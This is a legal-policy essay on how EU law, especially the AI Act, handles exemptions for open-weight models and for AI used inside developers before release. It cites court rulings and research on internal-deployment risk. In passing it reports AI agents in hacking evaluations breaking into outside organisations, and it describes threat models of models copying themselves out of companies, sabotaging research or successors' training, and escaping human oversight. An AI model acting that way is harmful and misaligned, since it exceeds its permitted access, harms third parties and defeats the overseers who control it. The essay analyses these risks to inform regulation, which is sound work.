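Research and competition are much better reasons for exempting models below a certain level of capability than for exempting every open-weight model. A state that exempts only the less capable models can argue that the remaining risk is small enough for those benefits to outweigh it, without having to claim that openness makes the most dangerous models safe. The AI Act follows this approach. Under *Recital 104*, an open-source licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse a model with systemic risk from the Act's duties.

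Capability is a better basis than compute for deciding which models need a licence, as the comparison between GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5 suggests, but it is harder to measure and easier to dispute. With a compute threshold, developers can also tell before training whether they will need a licence.

It also matters whether the capability threshold is fixed. If a state exempts open-weight models only until they can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, models will lose the exemption as they improve. But if the state restricts whichever models are the most capable at the time, it will exempt open-weight models as capable as those it restricted a few months earlier.

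A government could defend a threshold that moves over time by arguing that society adapts to new capabilities. For example, an alarming capability may become manageable once software companies have fixed the weaknesses it exploits. This argument is plausible if open-weight models are two years behind, but much less so if they are four months behind. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. If the lag disappeared, exempted and restricted models would have the same capabilities at the same time, and the government would need another reason to treat them differently.

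The length of the lag also affects how often the legislature must review the exemption. In Arcelor, the Court expected reviews at reasonable intervals. Three years may be reasonable for chemical plants, but it is several times as long as open-weight models would take to overtake today's closed frontier.

### Does weak enforcement count as inconsistency?

A rule can apply to open-weight models and still be hard to enforce. Suppose a developer with no staff or assets in Europe publishes a model with systemic risk without evaluating it. The Commission can fine the developer but may be unable to collect the money, and an order to withdraw the model would not delete the copies. A European developer of closed models that had paid for every required test would in practice be bound by a rule that its competitor ignored.

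The guidelines close part of this gap. If a foreign developer first supplies its model outside the EU and another company builds it into a product for the EU market, the European Commission treats the foreign developer as the provider. If that developer has clearly excluded the EU, the company selling the product takes on the provider's duties instead. The Commission can therefore usually identify someone responsible for a commercial product.

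The AI Act applies less to people who download a model and change it. They become providers only if they significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether they used more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this criterion. Someone who removed a model's safeguards with less compute would normally have no duties as a provider, although criminal law could still apply to what they did with the model.

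The gambling cases suggest that a court would distinguish between what the authorities cannot prevent and what they choose to tolerate. In *Stoß*, the Court of Justice of the European Union excused "certain difficulties" with foreign websites, partly because states still had legal means to make operators comply "as effectively as possible". In *Ladbrokes*, the Court treated blocking Dutch residents' access to a foreign betting site as an indispensable part of the protection the Netherlands sought to provide.

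The comparison with gambling is imperfect because open weights are harder to block than a betting website. A foreign bookmaker has to keep taking bets, so blocking its site interrupts the business. A developer needs to publish weights only once, and people can then share copies even if the authorities block the original download page. A challenger could argue that this enforcement problem goes well beyond "certain difficulties", and that restricting a closed model achieves nothing once an equally capable open one is free to download.

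That argument is weaker because open-weight models lag closed ones by several months. Restricting closed models therefore still delays dangerous capabilities and gives defenders time to prepare. The delay may be longer if open-weight developers learn from closed models, since slowing the closed ones would then slow the open ones too. A rule that delays these capabilities by six months can be suitable for reducing the harm from cyberattacks, but a government that promised to prevent such attacks altogether would struggle to show that the rule was achieving that aim.

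The authorities' position would be weaker if they did not try to enforce the rules against open-weight developers. They can ask a foreign developer for its test results, warn European companies about an untested model, and act against those that sell products built on it. If they pursued only closed developers, a court could reasonably conclude that they were tolerating breaches by open-weight developers. Their position would be weaker still if ministries used the same untested open-weight model themselves because it was cheap, much as the German Länder advertised lotteries while closing private betting shops.

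## Does leaving out AI used inside companies make AI restrictions inconsistent?

An AI rule that applies only once a developer releases a model does not cover what the developer does with the model before then. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, but an early version had been available inside the company since 24 February. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch, and a developer may never release some models. It is disputed whether the AI Act has this gap.

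### Does the AI Act cover internal deployment?

The Act is unclear about whether it covers internal deployment. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) calls the question open but argues that the Act probably covers most internal deployment. The answer may differ between AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them.

There is a fairly strong case that the Act covers AI systems used inside companies. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers "putting into service" AI systems in the EU, and Article 3(11) defines that phrase to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its Dublin staff an internal coding agent has therefore arguably put a system into service. If only staff in San Francisco use the agent, the Act may not apply, although Pistillo thinks it could if they send the agent's output to colleagues in Europe.

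Pistillo also suggests that internal use might count as "placing on the market", because other EU texts treat use in a company's own business as commercial activity. This reading seems strained, since the Act has a separate term for own use.

For a frontier developer, however, covering the system may not change much. The Act's main duties for systems apply to high-risk uses, and writing code is probably not one of them. Its systemic-risk duties apply to providers of models, and Article 2(1)(a) mentions models only when a provider places them on the market. Read literally, it excludes a model that is never supplied to customers.

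Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model can do little useful work without tools, computing power and permission to use them, so most internal uses involve a system. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on specialised models but not those built on general-purpose models, which are usually more capable.

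The same recital also contains probably the best argument against coverage. Under it, the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission draws the same line in its FAQ. An internal assistant that summarises contracts for the legal department would be exempt. A model that helps to train the company's next commercial model is harder to place, but a court could reasonably call that work essential to the product. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, does not mention the recital's exemption for internal processes.

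Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which suggests that the recital's exception for internal processes is meant for less capable models. But a recital cannot override an article, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer would argue that this exclusion covers its internal research agents.

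### The two research exclusions

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Because of the word "sole", a model that staff also use to write commercial software would not qualify. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, without defining either. Pistillo therefore borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation. Under that regulation, research is scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented if it involves developing a product or scaling up its production.

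By analogy, the exclusion would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive people in order to study how deception arises, but not an agent that looks for ways to use the company's chips more efficiently. Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project, and a discovery made for purely scientific reasons can end up in the next commercial model. It is also unclear how the exclusion applies if a company builds a system solely for research on top of a general-purpose model that it uses for many other things.

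Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a provider puts a model or system into service or places it on the market. Pistillo reads this exclusion as ending when staff start using the system for their work. If internal use does not count as putting a system into service, the exclusion covers it too, until public release. Even on Pistillo's reading, it isn't clear which stages of training and testing the exclusion covers.

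The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the Act, pays more attention to internal use:

- It defines the use of a model to include use by the signatory itself.
- It lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.
- It requires protection against insiders, including models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work.
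- It requires signatories to assess risks along the model's entire lifecycle, including development before release.

However, the Code cannot extend the Act. It binds only its signatories, and only for models that the Act already covers. A company that releases a model may have to account for risks that arose before release, but a company that never releases its model can still argue that it has no obligations.

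### How other laws deal with internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU rules with two American state laws and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. The consistency requirement does not apply to the American texts, but they show what a European legislature could write. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both expressly require large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access.

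| | Does it reach internal use? | When must a developer report or reassess? | What can the authorities learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and Code | Probably, with an exclusion for purely scientific research | When the model changes materially, in the developer's judgment | General safety framework and serious incidents; detailed reports only when the model reaches the market |
| SB 53 | Yes | Quarterly summaries of internal risks, yearly review of its framework | Confidential summaries, incidents within 15 days, disclosures by protected whistleblowers |
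| RAISE Act | Yes, if the model has a link to New York | As in California | Confidential summaries, incidents within 72 hours, a register of developers |
| AIREA | On paper, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only to outside release | Evaluation before release, yearly updates to Congress | Code, data and model weights, but only on request |

Kwon and Casper found three gaps that recur across these texts. The texts' scope is unclear. For example, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company but do not define the word. Their checks also suit products that change in distinct versions, whereas a company can retrain an internal model every day and give it new tools. Each change may seem too minor to report, even if together they make the model much more capable.

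The third gap is that regulators often can't tell which internal models exist. AIREA would let officials demand a company's code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. New York's register lists the large developers, but not the models they run internally.

California's and New York's laws come closer to a consistent rule than AIREA does, because they attach a duty to internal use itself. The duty may still achieve little. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies must describe their safeguards and follow their own plans, but that the laws set no minimum standard for those plans. Companies may also replace the quarterly timetable with another reasonable schedule.

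### Is internal use as dangerous as release?

Companies often give internal models more access than they give customer chatbots. According to Kwon and Casper, an internal research system may read the company's private code, write new code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Staff can also use "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request so that they can measure a model's capabilities. The most capable models are usually internal, and outside researchers have had no chance to find their faults.

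Delaney and colleagues group the main dangers of internal AI use under sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse by insiders, and the copying of model weights out of the company. A faulty model that helps write the training data for its successor could pass the fault on before anyone noticed. The company would then release the successor to the public, so internal use could cause harm outside the company.

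Internal use, however, probably creates less risk of misuse by strangers than public release does. A company knows who its employees are, can vet them and can switch a model off, and a few thousand staff will attempt fewer crimes than millions of customers. Delaney and colleagues also think that outsiders would find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. But the risk that the company loses control of the model is probably comparable or greater with internal use.

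Testing has already caused damage outside the companies. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into outside organisations during evaluations.

Both companies were testing the models when the breaches happened. An agent told to hack a practice target is more likely to attack a real one than an agent tidying up code, so the incidents are weak evidence of how dangerous ordinary internal use is. But they do show that a model can harm outsiders even when no customer has access to it.

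How much a release rule leaves out depends on the length of the internal period and the danger during it. Suppose a model spends *w* weeks inside the company and *m* weeks on the market, and that an accident is *k* times as likely in an internal week as in a week on the market. If the weekly risks are small, the share that arises before release is about

wk / (wk + m).

If a model spends six weeks inside the company and a year on the market, with equal risk each week, a rule that applies at release misses about 10% of the total risk. If internal use is ten times as dangerous per week, that share rises to 54%. With six months inside, as for GPT-4, and the same tenfold danger, it would be 83%. The multiples are invented, and the formula leaves out internal use that continues after release. Counting that use would increase the share.

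### A release rule that protects customers

Suppose a member state requires a licence to sell access to a frontier model but lets the developer use the same model internally without one, and suppose the AI Act leaves room for such a law. The comparison in Hartlauer starts from the law's aim. If the aim is to protect customers from unreliable or unsafe products, a court would compare sales to customers with the use of the same model by the developer's staff.

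The next question is whether the exempted use can damage that aim as much as the restricted use. An employee may get bad advice from an unreleased model, but no customer has bought the model. The exempted use poses little comparable risk, so the state has little to explain, and the rule is probably consistent. The exemption is very large, but its size doesn't matter because it removes almost nothing from the market that the law protects.

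Exempting internal use is awkward when a company uses an unreleased model to moderate customers' posts or analyse their private behaviour, both of which Kwon and Casper mention as possible internal uses. A customer who never had access to the model could then wrongly lose their account because of it. A state could avoid this problem by drawing a line like the one in Recital 97, which keeps internal processes within the rules if they affect people's rights or are essential to a service.

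### A release rule that prevents loss of control

If the state adopts the same licence because it fears losing control of the models, the comparator is still the unreleased model, but different effects matter. The model might copy itself to computers outside the company, interfere with tests or sabotage the training of its successor. The European Commission counts loss of control among the systemic risks that developers must assess under the AI Act.

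A model can have dangerous capabilities before the company starts selling it. Release adds users and gives hostile ones a chance to defeat the safeguards, but internal use may involve fewer safeguards and far more access to sensitive computers. Under Hartlauer, a challenger could probably show that the exemption is inconsistent by showing that internal use and release are liable to have equivalent effects. The challenger would not have to prove that an internal model had ever escaped.

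The state would then have to explain why it exempted internal use, and without an explanation it could lose, as Austria did in Hartlauer. It could not rely on the difference between a product and an internal tool, because that difference has little effect on whether the company can keep control of the AI. Even though the licence would prevent some accidents, a court applying Hartlauer could still find it unsuitable.

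A frontier developer that challenges the exemption for internal use might face an objection that Hartlauer did not. The developer normally benefits from the exemption too, whereas Hartlauer had no group practice. This weakens any complaint of unfair treatment, but the Court in Hartlauer objected to the mismatch between the law's aim and its reach. A company that only sells models could also point to another that needs no licence because it uses an equally capable model only internally, perhaps to trade shares or design drugs.

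The state's position would be weaker if its rules led companies to keep models for internal use instead of releasing them. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because a release would help their competitors. A demanding licence would give companies another reason to keep such models internal, where they could continue using them to build more capable ones. If internal use is more dangerous per week than public use, the licence could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. A ban on release that allowed unlimited internal use would be even harder to defend.

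A member state would not have to account for AI used inside companies in California, because it cannot regulate that use. Similarly, in Stoß, Germany did not have to answer for foreign betting websites.

An EU rule would have a better chance. The Court would ask whether leaving out internal use was manifestly inappropriate, and the EU could say that it was regulating a new field in stages. The Court might not need to decide this for the AI Act. Where possible, EU courts interpret legislation in a way that keeps it valid, so they could adopt Pistillo's reading that the Act covers internal deployment. A developer that challenged the Act over this gap might therefore end up with additional duties.

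### Three defences of the exemption

A government could argue that research needs freedom, but this supports a narrow exclusion like Article 2(6) far better than an exemption for everything that happens inside a company. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research, and requiring a licence for every experiment would be a heavy burden on a university laboratory. These are good reasons to exempt experiments, but much internal use has nothing to do with research. A company that uses a model to draft contracts or repair commercial software is doing ordinary business, even if it learns something from watching the model.

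Even real research poses a risk if the model is powerful enough. A small model trained to deceive can be fairly safe on a closed network, but a frontier model that runs thousands of experiments with little supervision is much more dangerous. A court would probably care more about the company's controls on the model than about what the company calls the project.

A government could also argue that internal use is too hard to observe. Kwon and Casper take this difficulty seriously but note that other industries manage it. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial plans before they test a medicine on people. The Court has excused difficulties in enforcing a restriction, but it doesn't obviously follow that a government may impose no duty at all. A state can require companies to register, keep records and report accidents, and it can protect employees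 who disclose breaches. The difficulty of observing internal use is therefore a better reason to choose duties that officials can check than to exempt internal use.

The most persuasive defence of exempting internal use is that companies need it for safety testing. A company has to run a model to find out whether it would help someone attack a power grid, and may have to remove the model's safeguards to get a useful answer. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial that measured how much the model helped people plan virology experiments. If a company needed a safety licence before running such tests, it could not gather the evidence required to get one.

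An exemption for testing therefore serves the restriction's own aim. It resembles the Tyrolean exemption for local lorries, which the Court accepted because of how the ban was meant to work. But the July 2026 incidents weaken the case for exempting tests without conditions, because they involved tests that went out of control. The AI Act addresses this only partly. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials, not to a laboratory test that reaches a real company by mistake.

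### A narrower exemption for testing

A state worried about loss of control could require a licence for both release and internal use, and exempt only testing. The company would have to notify the authorities before testing began, keep the model isolated from outside networks and limit access to named staff. It would also have to report any escape or attempted sabotage within days. The exemption would end after a fixed period, or earlier if staff began to rely on the model for other work.

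An exemption for testing would do well on most of the five questions. Testing poses a comparable risk, but the exemption would be small and its reason would serve the law's aim. It would also be temporary and supervised, like the German exception for pharmacists' heirs. The state would at least have an explanation for the exemption, which Austria lacked.

Delaney and colleagues propose that whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it write a report arguing that doing so is safe. The report would have to contain enough for an official to judge whether the company's controls work. It would cover what both models and disloyal employees are capable of, what might lead them to cause harm, and what opportunities the company gives them to do so. The company would send the details of its defences against insiders to the regulator confidentially, because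 publishing them could help the people they are meant to stop.

Reporting alone might not be enough. If a state requires a licence for release but only a quarterly summary for equally risky internal use, it still has to explain why a summary is sufficient. It could argue that the company's staff are easier to supervise than the public, but that argument holds only if someone checks the summaries. The explanation would be much stronger if an inspector could look at the test results and speak to the staff.

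The hardest part is deciding when testing ends. Kwon and Casper observe that a model may move gradually from experiments to work the company depends on, with no single moment of deployment. They suggest judging by what the model does, such as whether the company relies on its work, or limiting how much computing power it may use before the full rules apply. Officials could verify a computing limit more easily, but it might cut short a careful test of a harmless model while allowing a brief, dangerous use of another. A state could apply both tests, end the exemption when either is met, and let a company apply for more time if it can show that the model is still isolated.
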